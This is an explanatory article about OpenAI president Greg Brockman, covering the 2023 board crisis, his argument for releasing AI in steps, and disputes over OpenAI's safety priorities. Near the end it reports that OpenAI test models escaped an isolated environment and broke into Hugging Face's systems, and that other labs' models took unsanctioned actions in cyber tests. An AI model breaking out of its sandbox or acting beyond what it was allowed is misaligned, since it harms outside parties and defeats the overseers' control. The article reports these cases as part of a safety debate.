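# Greg Brockman on iterative deployment, AI safety and AI politics

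## Who Greg Brockman is and what he did in the November 2023 board crisis

Greg Brockman is a co-founder and the president of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He is an engineer by background and has spent much of the company's history turning its research into working systems. He is a prominent advocate of releasing AI in steps and learning from its use, and since 2025 he has been a large donor to political groups that favour the AI industry. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed Brockman as chairman. Both men were back at OpenAI within a week. The people involved still disagree about why the board acted, especially about whether AI safety had much to do with it.

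### From Stripe to OpenAI

Brockman grew up in North Dakota, studied at Harvard and then MIT, and dropped out in 2010 to join the online payments startup Stripe. He was its fourth employee and became its first chief technology officer, according to Goldman's *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (2025). At Stripe he ran a weekly reading group on the long-term future and safety of AI, a subject that was then mostly philosophy. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), he said he changed fields because he could think of no better use for his career than a chance to make AI turn out "slightly better than it would without me".

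Stripe's co-founder Patrick Collison sent Brockman to Altman for advice, half hoping that Altman would talk him into staying at the company. Altman was also thinking about an AI project. In 2015 the two founded OpenAI with the researcher Ilya Sutskever, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and others. Goldman writes that Brockman essentially ran the laboratory in its early years, while Altman still led the startup incubator Y Combinator. Altman became chief executive in 2019. A former engineer told Goldman that Brockman built the first version of OpenAI's first commercial product, an interface for outside developers, in about one weekend.

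OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman told Stratechery that the founders had expected a moment everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, and that no such moment came. He now calls the concept "blurry". A board with this mission therefore has to oversee progress toward AGI without an agreed way to tell when it has been reached.

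Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard partly because modern systems learn their behaviour from data and feedback, so nobody can predict how a model will act by reading its code. In courtroom testimony, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, compared building models to alchemy rather than chemistry and said there is no clear-cut test for safety (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board to review new models before release, and this board became important in the later dispute.

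### How a nonprofit board came to control a company

Altman proposed that OpenAI start as a nonprofit. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors have a duty to its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, told a jury in 2026 that the directors do not manage the organisation day to day, but they choose the chief executive and may dismiss one who fails the mission (reported by Piedmont Exedra).

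Within a few years the founders decided they also needed a for-profit entity to attract talent and raise large sums. Musk, who had donated $38 million, wanted control of it, but the other founders refused, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk left the board in 2018. Brockman later testified that no one person should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI", as quoted in *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*.

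The result was a business that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board kept the final say. Microsoft put in $10 billion in 2023, yet it learned of Altman's dismissal only a minute before the public did, a source told Axios. The arrangement had an obvious weak point, which is that part-time directors depend on executives to tell them what is going on. (OpenAI restructured in October 2025 into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.)

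In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at the company. The other three were Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

### The dismissal and the return

Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He said in a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025, partly reproduced in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A series of board departures created that majority. The three outside directors asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and a separate memo criticizing Brockman. He used disappearing emails because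 he feared a leak.

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November the three outside directors and Sutskever signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman published his own timeline of the next day, reproduced in full in Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023). At noon Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. At 12:19 Sutskever texted Brockman to ask for a quick call, and at 12:23 he sent the link. On that call Brockman learned that he was losing his board seat but was "vital to the company" and would keep his job.

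Brockman testified in 2026 that the call lasted eight minutes and that nobody gave him a reason, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The board planned for him to stay on and report to the new chief executive, but he resigned within hours. He wrote "based on today's news, I quit" in a post quoted in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (Giles, 2023). He told the jury that the board's decision had felt "wrongly conceived, wrongly executed".

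Brockman described the following 72 hours at length on the podcast that accompanies Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*. Metacast's *Ai Goes Parabolic* (2026) dates the episode to 22 April 2026. The morning after the dismissal, the group met at Altman's house and designed a backup company called "Phoenix". This matches Brockman's testimony that several colleagues had quit alongside him and that he expected to start a new AI company with Altman. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called to ask whether something terrible had happened. Brockman said no, and a startup inside Microsoft became another option. Good Morning America recounted that Microsoft soon announced it had hired both men to lead a new AI unit.

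Meanwhile the board was losing support. That weekend its members discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever objected, and by his account the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles on Anthropic's side. The board also replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft. Murati signed first, and Sutskever had signed by Monday morning. In Brockman's podcast account, the turning point was a tweet by Sutskever.

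Murati and Sutskever both wanted Altman back but did not withdraw what they had said about him, so the letter should not be read as a verdict on his honesty. Murati, whose complaints had contributed to the memo, testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever said he signed to keep it from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

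On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor as chair, and the economist Larry Summers. Brockman returned to his job but not to the board. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman said that he and Brockman were "partners in running this company".

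### Rival explanations

Brockman told Stratechery that the crisis came from "interpersonal tensions" that had built up and that the leadership had not dealt with early enough. He said the causes were mostly not technological and did not see the sudden success of ChatGPT as a direct cause, though he acknowledged that everyone at OpenAI felt the weight of the stakes.

Much of the record supports him. Murati testified that her problem with Altman was not safety but "Sam creating chaos", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes Business Insider. Among other grievances in his memo, Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor refusing when Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Brockman was also involved in the boardroom quarrels. He testified that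 he had supported removing Toner, and removing D'Angelo or at least excluding him from some business after Quora launched a competing chatbot, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. Toner and D'Angelo were two of the four directors who later voted Altman out.

But "interpersonal tensions" leaves out the complaint the directors put first, that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them. Fortune (2023) reported the board's announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two days later the board added that his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Toner testified to a pattern of behaviour, with no single cause, involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. She said she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO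 was telling us". Altman disputes all this and testified that he is honest and trustworthy.

The strongest evidence that safety concerns did not cause Altman's dismissal comes from WilmerHale, the law firm that the new board hired to investigate. It conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It judged that the board's public statement had accurately given the board's reasons. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but in haste, without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

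WilmerHale had better access than any outsider, but OpenAI published only a summary of its review, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed what it found. The directors who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, though Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. The summary describes a loss of trust only between the board and Altman, but Taylor told reporters that it extended to "Sam and Greg".

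The sworn testimony points to a narrower safety issue. According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board. Sutskever's memo described a similar episode involving GPT-4 Turbo. His account adds little independent evidence because he got it from Murati, did not speak to the executive whose opinion was in question, and admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman misled the board "on multiple occasions" about safety processes.

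These accounts conflict less than they seem to. WilmerHale's finding is about why the board acted, and nothing in the testimony suggests that the directors had seen a dangerous model or wanted to halt a particular product. The former directors were concerned about whether they could do their job, which included overseeing safety. McCauley told the court that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). On this evidence, safety was probably part of why Altman's candour mattered so much to some directors, but not what triggered the dismissal.

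All the main witnesses have interests of their own. Musk was suing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, and wanted both men removed from their posts. Zeff reported in *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* that Brockman defended a stake in the company worth about $30 billion. Murati and Sutskever now run competing companies. Sutskever's testimony is perhaps the hardest to dismiss as self-serving, because he also held about $7 billion of OpenAI's equity and was damaging the reputation of Altman, who runs the company.

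The evidence about Brockman's own conduct is thinner. Goldman, citing Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist*, reports that Sutskever's second memo described "alleged bullying", and that a judge ordered Sutskever to produce the memo. An OpenAI spokesperson said the claims were untrue. Sutskever also wrote that Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, which he heard from Murati and never checked. Brockman's own account, in which Collison hoped he would stay, contradicts this. McCauley said the directors had heard second-hand reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees about an "evil coup". The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk* reports that Musk's lawyers used Brockman's 2017 diary to portray him as an opportunist over the for-profit plan, a reading he disputed on the stand.

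### Leave, return and present duties

Brockman went on leave in August 2024, about nine months after the crisis. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the leave on 6 August, three months after Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning AI smarter than people, left the company. Brockman said he would be away until the end of the year and called it his first chance to relax since co-founding OpenAI. Some news outlets reported that he and Altman had agreed on the break because his demanding style was causing friction. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman the decision was Brockman's own. When Stratechery's interviewer asked whether the leave was connected to the events of 2023, Brockman talked about 2023 but not the leave.

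He returned in November 2024, earlier than planned, and set up a group called Scaling to secure and run the computing power that OpenAI's models need. A year later he was leading a build-out of data centres to which the company had committed roughly $1.4 trillion, when its revenue was reportedly about $13 billion a year. By September 2026 he was also the public face of a major model release, Astra. He told Stratechery that he had focused that year on assembling a leadership team and narrowing what OpenAI works on, which included cancelling the video product Sora. He also said the company had carried a lot of "management debt" a couple of years earlier, which he believes it has since resolved.

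## Brockman's case for releasing AI in steps

Iterative deployment means releasing a series of gradually stronger AI systems and using the lessons from each to make the next one safer. In TIME's profile of him, Brockman called adopting it "the most important decision we've made in OpenAI's history". The alternative he has in mind is for a laboratory to build a very powerful system in private, decide by itself that the system is safe, and release it all at once. He said in 2023 that he did not know how to carry out that plan, but that perhaps someone else did.

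### His earlier view

In June 2018, Brockman testified at a congressional hearing on AGI research, held to understand the state of the technology and the difference between narrow and general AI (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). This time he emphasized rapid change, which he called the core danger of AGI because the world could end up somewhere bad before anyone noticed where it was heading (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). He also thought AGI might come sooner than most people believed. The computing power behind the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months for six years, a 300,000-fold increase.

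His remedies were to leave enough time to get safety right, avoid a race (especially a military one), measure progress, and prepare for international coordination. He did not propose learning about safety from public releases, and he told Congress that "we don't have the luxury of waiting to see how AGI starts affecting society" before dealing with its problems. By 2023 he still feared sudden change, but he wanted to prevent it by putting weaker systems into public use first.

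### The argument in 2023

Brockman made the case twice in April 2023, a month after OpenAI launched its model GPT-4. He wrote a Twitter post, and he discussed the subject on stage with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, after giving the talk *The inside story of ChatGPT's astonishing potential*.

Brockman starts from the poor record of predictions about AI. The video commentary *GPT 5 Will be Released 'Incrementally'* quotes his remark that confident, incorrect predictions from experts are perhaps the most common theme in AI's history. He told Anderson that people had been saying for 70 years that neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, would not work. In a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced, he wrote that one way to catch such errors is to give the technology "early and frequent contact with reality" while its makers develop and improve it.

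Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own mistaken predictions. Its staff feared that people would use GPT-3, an earlier model, mainly to spread misinformation and sway elections, but the most common misuse was Viagra spam. ChatGPT's popularity also surprised Brockman. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had to pay about 200 testers to use it before launch, and that he did not expect people to love a product running on GPT-3.5 when the company already had something much better. After launch, demand broke one system after another, including the login page.

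Brockman also argues that use exposes faults while the stakes are still low. When OpenAI first showed GPT-4 to Khan Academy, an education nonprofit, the staff noticed that it went along with students' wrong arithmetic. Sal Khan, the founder, spent 20 hours of his own time correcting it, and over a couple of months OpenAI trained the model to push back. This was early access for one partner, so it mostly supports the claim that outsiders find faults a developer has missed. Brockman makes the larger claim that millions of users do the same, and that each round of feedback shapes the next system.

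Release also gives everyone else time to see the systems in action and say what they want from them before the systems become very powerful. Brockman told Anderson that they would not be having their debate if the technology had stayed in the laboratory.

Brockman thinks a long delay in building AI would make the eventual jump in capability bigger. Computers and algorithms keep improving whether or not a laboratory combines them into a working system. If nobody does, the result is an "overhang", a growing gap between what people could build and what they have built. Whoever finally closes the gap suddenly gets a very powerful system, and nobody else has had time to adjust. Brockman said that he once asked himself, in a hotel room in Puerto Rico, whether he would rather have AGI five years away or 500, and chose 500, but he doesn't think anyone has that choice. He also said the best path "may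 shift", so he was not defending release under all conditions.

### Releasing checkpoints, with a worked example

Brockman's most concrete proposal in the April post was to release successive checkpoints of a single training run, so that the public would get a series of slightly better models instead of the infrequent, major upgrades OpenAI had made until then. Training gradually adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and the developer can save a copy, called a checkpoint, at any point. In the video commentary's hypothetical example, a GPT-4.2 and a GPT-4.3 would arrive before any GPT-5.

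An invented example shows the intended benefit. Suppose a developer's public model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and its next model will score 80 when training ends. The developer can release only the finished model, or release four checkpoints that score 50, 60, 70 and 80. Suppose also that users can get working attack code from any model scoring above 55 by splitting a request over several innocent-looking messages.

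With a single release, the public model's score jumps 40 points in a day. Testers have to examine all the new abilities at once, and anyone who discovers the trick can use it on a model that scores 80. With four releases, the first checkpoint causes no trouble and the trick starts working on the second, which scores 60. Testers then have only 10 points of new ability to search for the cause, and anyone misusing the model has a weaker tool. The developer can correct its filters and training before releasing the checkpoint that scores 70.

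If the developer fixes the 60-point checkpoint by retraining it, the fix does not carry over to later checkpoints from the original run, so the developer has to apply it again and check that it still works. The developer may also already have the 80-point model when it releases the 60-point one. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training by about August 2022, three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on the weaker GPT-3.5. Releasing in steps makes the increase in capability more gradual for the public, but it doesn't reduce the risk from stronger models inside the company.

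### OpenAI's statements of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI had adopted the general idea in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), before Brockman's April post. The company wrote that it wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems because a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one. A gradual transition would let society adapt and governments regulate while the stakes were relatively low, and fewer decisions would allow only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if the downsides of deployment came to outweigh the upsides. It also thought that AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes quickly, and that the final stages of the transition would probably be fast.

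Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) put more weight on how AI progress works. The company said it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, developers could only practise for that moment by treating present systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

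In 2023 OpenAI mostly treated gradual change as a goal that releases would help to achieve, though it already described AGI as a point on a continuum. In 2025 it treated continuous progress as a fact and relied on it, which makes its case for release weaker if progress turns out to be uneven. But it called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also said that if risks became unacceptable, it might test a model only in controlled settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

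### The dispute over GPT-2

In 2025 OpenAI presented its handling of GPT-2, a language model from February 2019, as an example of the outsized caution that went with its old expectation of a sudden leap. Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of misuse and gave a few news outlets a demo. It later released a partial version, and the full model months after that. Critics at the time called the fears overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

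Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in the GPT-2 discussions, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He was more worried that OpenAI now seemed to put the burden of proof on people who urge caution. As he read the statement, they need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will "just keep shipping". He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

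Brundage seems to be right about the history. Releasing a demo, then a partial version, then the full model is a release in steps. It was technically staged deployment, which widens access to one model, whereas iterative deployment covers a series of models, but the reasoning is much the same. His charge about the burden of proof rests more on tone, and the 2025 statement partly answers it. OpenAI wrote there that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it tries to start on safeguards even when nobody is yet being harmed. The company did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

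The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), draws a different lesson from GPT-2. Critics had demanded that OpenAI immediately let anyone download the full model, when nobody knew what the effects would be. The effects turned out to be negligible, but OpenAI learned this while it could still turn the model off. Mowshowitz regards learning in this way as the purpose of iterative deployment. His point also applies to Brockman's story about Viagra spam, because a harmless outcome can show that a fear was mistaken without showing that it was a mistake to check.

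### Whether progress is gradual enough

Brockman's argument holds only if progress is gradual, faults become visible in use, people can correct the resulting harm, and developers have time to learn between releases.

He had some evidence for the first. He told Anderson that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance on coding problems from models 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and that even nuclear weapons look like part of a fairly smooth rise in capability. But an average can rise smoothly even when one ability changes abruptly, like the trick that starts working at 55 in the invented example. His premise about failed predictions also weakens his case here, because people who cannot predict the next system cannot be sure it is only a small step from the current one.

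Mowshowitz agrees with iterative deployment for present systems, given proper precautions, but objects that some new models bring "phase changes", after which the old safety measures stop working or no longer fit the threats. He lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, among the plausible past cases, and expects the most important ones to come later. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best when releases are very frequent and change little each time, and that OpenAI's systems might differ too much for that. Checkpoints would help with Trager's problem, at least within one training run, but would help less when the developer changes the training method.

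Gradual progress can also be very fast. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), an essay by an individual author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this point against OpenAI's contrast between gradual and sudden progress. OpenAI expects AGI to make the world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. Such a change would not be slow or manageable just because it could be extrapolated from a trend line.

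Events in 2026 give this group of objections some support. In September OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Brockman told Stratechery that models a couple of months earlier had been much less capable. Astra does not prove that progress is discontinuous, because a model can cross a threshold even when capabilities improve smoothly, but OpenAI still needed stronger safeguards for that one step.

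### Hidden faults and irreversible harm

Brockman described how faults can stay hidden. He said in his TED talk that if you ask a child to clean a room and inspect only the floor, you may be teaching the child to stuff the toys in the closet. Checking a summary of a book is harder than checking a sum, because you have to read the book. He proposed extending trust one task at a time, as models build up a track record, and using AI to help people supervise AI.

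In its 2025 statement, OpenAI gives the example of research in which AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws. The MIRI author replies that this work dates from June 2022, a year before OpenAI warned that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). OpenAI concedes that using greater intelligence to align such systems is "not yet proven".

Developers can miss a model's abilities as well as its faults. Forlini's *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports Brockman's suggestion that companies were struggling to measure everything their models could do. After an OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company, he wrote that OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says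 OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* (2026). OpenAI had not chosen this attack on another company, though Brockman's defenders could still count it as another case of real-world experience correcting a failed prediction.

This affects whether people can correct the harm, which is easy when the harm is a wrong answer in a maths lesson. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them. The MIRI author takes the extreme case and argues that nobody has to run an experiment that would probably kill everyone, however informative it is. Brockman accepts something close to this. He said "absolutely not" when Anderson asked whether he would open a box that probably held wonderful gifts but had a one percent chance of unleashing "unimaginable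 evils".

Brockman's answer is to take smaller steps, while OpenAI would put more barriers between training and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes keeping models in sandboxes during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely in internal use, and then guarding against misuse and misalignment at scale after external release. Mowshowitz adds that a company can release more boldly when it keeps control of the model, because it has better options if something goes wrong. This seems right, but it narrows the original argument, because a developer has to learn more before public release when the possible harm is more serious.

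### Time to learn between releases

Scott Alexander criticized the pace of releases in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He wrote that a company that took gradualism seriously would release one AI, wait until society had adapted and alignment researchers had learned all they could from it, and only then release another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and it was about to announce GPT-4. In the invented example, four releases spaced a week apart would help little if the fault took a month to repair.

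Alexander also set out the best case he could make for OpenAI. Researchers learn more from stronger models, so a careful company might build a lead now and use it to slow down later, when the extra time is worth more. Using up the easy algorithmic improvements early would leave later progress dependent on bigger computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. This resembles Brockman's overhang argument. And a frightening but limited accident might prompt governments to act while they still had time. Alexander doubted all of it. Competitors had caught up with OpenAI within months, the alignment researchers he talked to already had as much work as they could handle, and the plan required companies to become more careful just as the stakes rose.

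Releases can shorten the available time by provoking competitors. Anderson told Brockman that Google and Meta were scrambling to catch up, and that some critics said OpenAI was forcing them to release without proper guardrails. Brockman replied that building in secret had always terrified him and that release was the only other path he could see. That is a reason to avoid secrecy, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT made other companies less careful. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT's main effects were a surge in AI spending and more money and attention for OpenAI, neither of which depends on whether progress is continuous.

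OpenAI waited about six months after training GPT-4 before launching it. Brockman now also argues that withholding a model has a downside. He told Stratechery that when developers restricted access to models with strong hacking skills, defenders lost time they could have spent fixing their systems. He calls the period before attackers get the same abilities "The Defender's Window". This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but a weaker one for general release, which would give attackers access too.

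Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". In September 2026 Brockman told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". Later that month OpenAI abandoned the release of a new model because of safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

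## Whether safety kept pace: Jan Leike's criticism, the May 2024 reply and later events

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting safety. This was more than two years before Brockman called safety almost the bottleneck to development. Leike had led the superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, who left the same week. OpenAI had set up the team less than a year earlier to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Brockman replied publicly the day after Leike explained his reasons.

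### Leike's charges

Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, until they reached a "breaking point", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

His more specific complaints were about resources. In posts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, was sometimes "struggling for compute" (computing power), and was finding its work harder. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort getting ready for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, preparedness, alignment and effects on society. He feared the company was not on course to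 get these right.

When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it publicly pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Later in May 2024, Fortune cited people familiar with the team, who said it never received close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. Techyes (2024) also mentions reports that OpenAI denied the team computing power before dissolving it, though this may come from the same reporting. Outsiders can't say how far short OpenAI fell without a figure for what the team received.

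Leike knew his team's situation first-hand and gave up his job over it, though he was competing for a scarce resource inside the company and would be expected to want more of it. Sutskever left on warmer terms and, as Goldman and Kahn report, expected OpenAI to succeed in making AGI safe and beneficial. His polite farewell is weaker evidence than Leike's detailed complaint, especially because Sutskever had tried to remove the chief executive six months earlier and then signed the letter to bring him back.

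### The reply of 18 May 2024

Brockman posted the reply for himself and Altman, and Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces it in full. They thanked Leike and said they wanted to explain OpenAI's overall strategy.

They began with OpenAI's efforts to raise awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI. The company had shown what larger AI systems could do, called for international governance of AGI before such calls were popular, and helped develop ways to assess AI for catastrophic risks. Leike had not disputed any of this. He had criticized the company's internal priorities, and OpenAI could have done all of this work and still been unprepared for the risks it warned about.

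They then wrote that OpenAI had been laying the foundations for safe release. They gave the example of GPT-4, which they said had taken a great deal of work to launch safely, and added that OpenAI had since used lessons from deployment to improve how its models behave and how it detects abuse. This partly answers Leike's charge about shiny products, because it describes real safety work on a product, but he was mainly worried about models that did not exist yet.

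Their next point was the closest to Leike's. They wrote that "the future is going to be harder than the past" and that OpenAI would have to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They cited the Preparedness Framework, a 2023 internal policy on what the company must do when a model reaches dangerous levels of capability. They expected future systems to use tools and take actions for people. They said making such systems safe would take "an enormous amount of foundational work", including on scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise AI whose work they can't easily check. They did not know when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for releases, and added that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

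Finally, they wrote that there is "no proven playbook" for the path to AGI and that empirical understanding can help. Neowin found the statement long-winded and vague, and took this part to mean that safety testing works best on actual products as companies develop them. That is Brockman's general argument for gradual release, but it only weakly answers Leike. He was asking for compute to do research, which also produces empirical understanding.

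Brockman and Altman did not mention the end of the superalignment team or the long disagreement over priorities. They also did not address the charge about computing power, the one OpenAI could most easily have answered with a number. Some of their promises, such as "careful consideration at every step", were too vague to check. They made firmer promises that OpenAI would use its Preparedness Framework, accept later release dates for safety, and maintain "world-class security".

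### Who was responsible for safety

OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team and said it was redistributing the work across the company. Less than two weeks after the reply, it announced a new Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions for all its projects. Morris (2024) reports in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman led the committee with fellow directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. They had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and report to the full board. OpenAI also revealed in the announcement that it had started training its next frontier model.

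Leike's disagreement had been with the company's leaders, so a committee led by the chief executive was a weak remedy. OpenAI later made a real improvement on paper. According to Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, it turned the committee into an independent board committee with authority to delay model launches over safety concerns.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what the company considered fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Miles Brundage left in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded his AGI readiness team too. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would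 dispute this. He treated whether they were on track to be ready in time as a separate question.

The reorganisations continued in February 2026, when OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. At the end of July it disbanded the preparedness team, which had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web, OpenAI gave the work to existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks, but did not say who now signs off on the assessments.

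A disbanded team's work can continue elsewhere, and there is a reasonable case for having the people who build models also make them safe. But four such changes in a little over two years make it hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI's safety effort grew with its models, as Brockman and Altman had promised.

Brockman's responsibilities grew over this period. Intelligibberish, citing The Information, reports that from spring 2026 OpenAI's safety staff answered to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and its security staff to Brockman. If this is right, Brockman became responsible for keeping the promise of world-class security. He also took over the duties of Fidji Simo, a senior executive who stepped down for health reasons in July. When CNBC asked about the departures of several executives that summer, he said they were not unusual and that OpenAI simply got more scrutiny than other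 companies.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it would take the results of its review to the Safety and Security Committee.

Anthropic and Meta also reported similar escapes during internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, only two of which involved an OpenAI model. So the incident is better evidence that safeguards had fallen behind across the industry than that OpenAI was unusually careless.

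Brockman gave two sets of answers to Fortune that week. At a roundtable for journalists, he said the incident was to some extent "indicative of just the moment that we're in". According to Forlini, he said OpenAI was taking the incident very seriously and looking at every part of its pipeline. He also hoped defenders would be able to use ten times as much computing power as anyone else to keep software secure.

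In the other interview, *What it's like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup*, Shontell (2026) asked Brockman what had surprised him most and how to prevent another breach. Brockman said the specific incident mattered less than the general level of capability models had reached. He was struck that Hugging Face had been unable to use OpenAI's model to defend itself, and he concluded that OpenAI should make such models more accessible to defenders.

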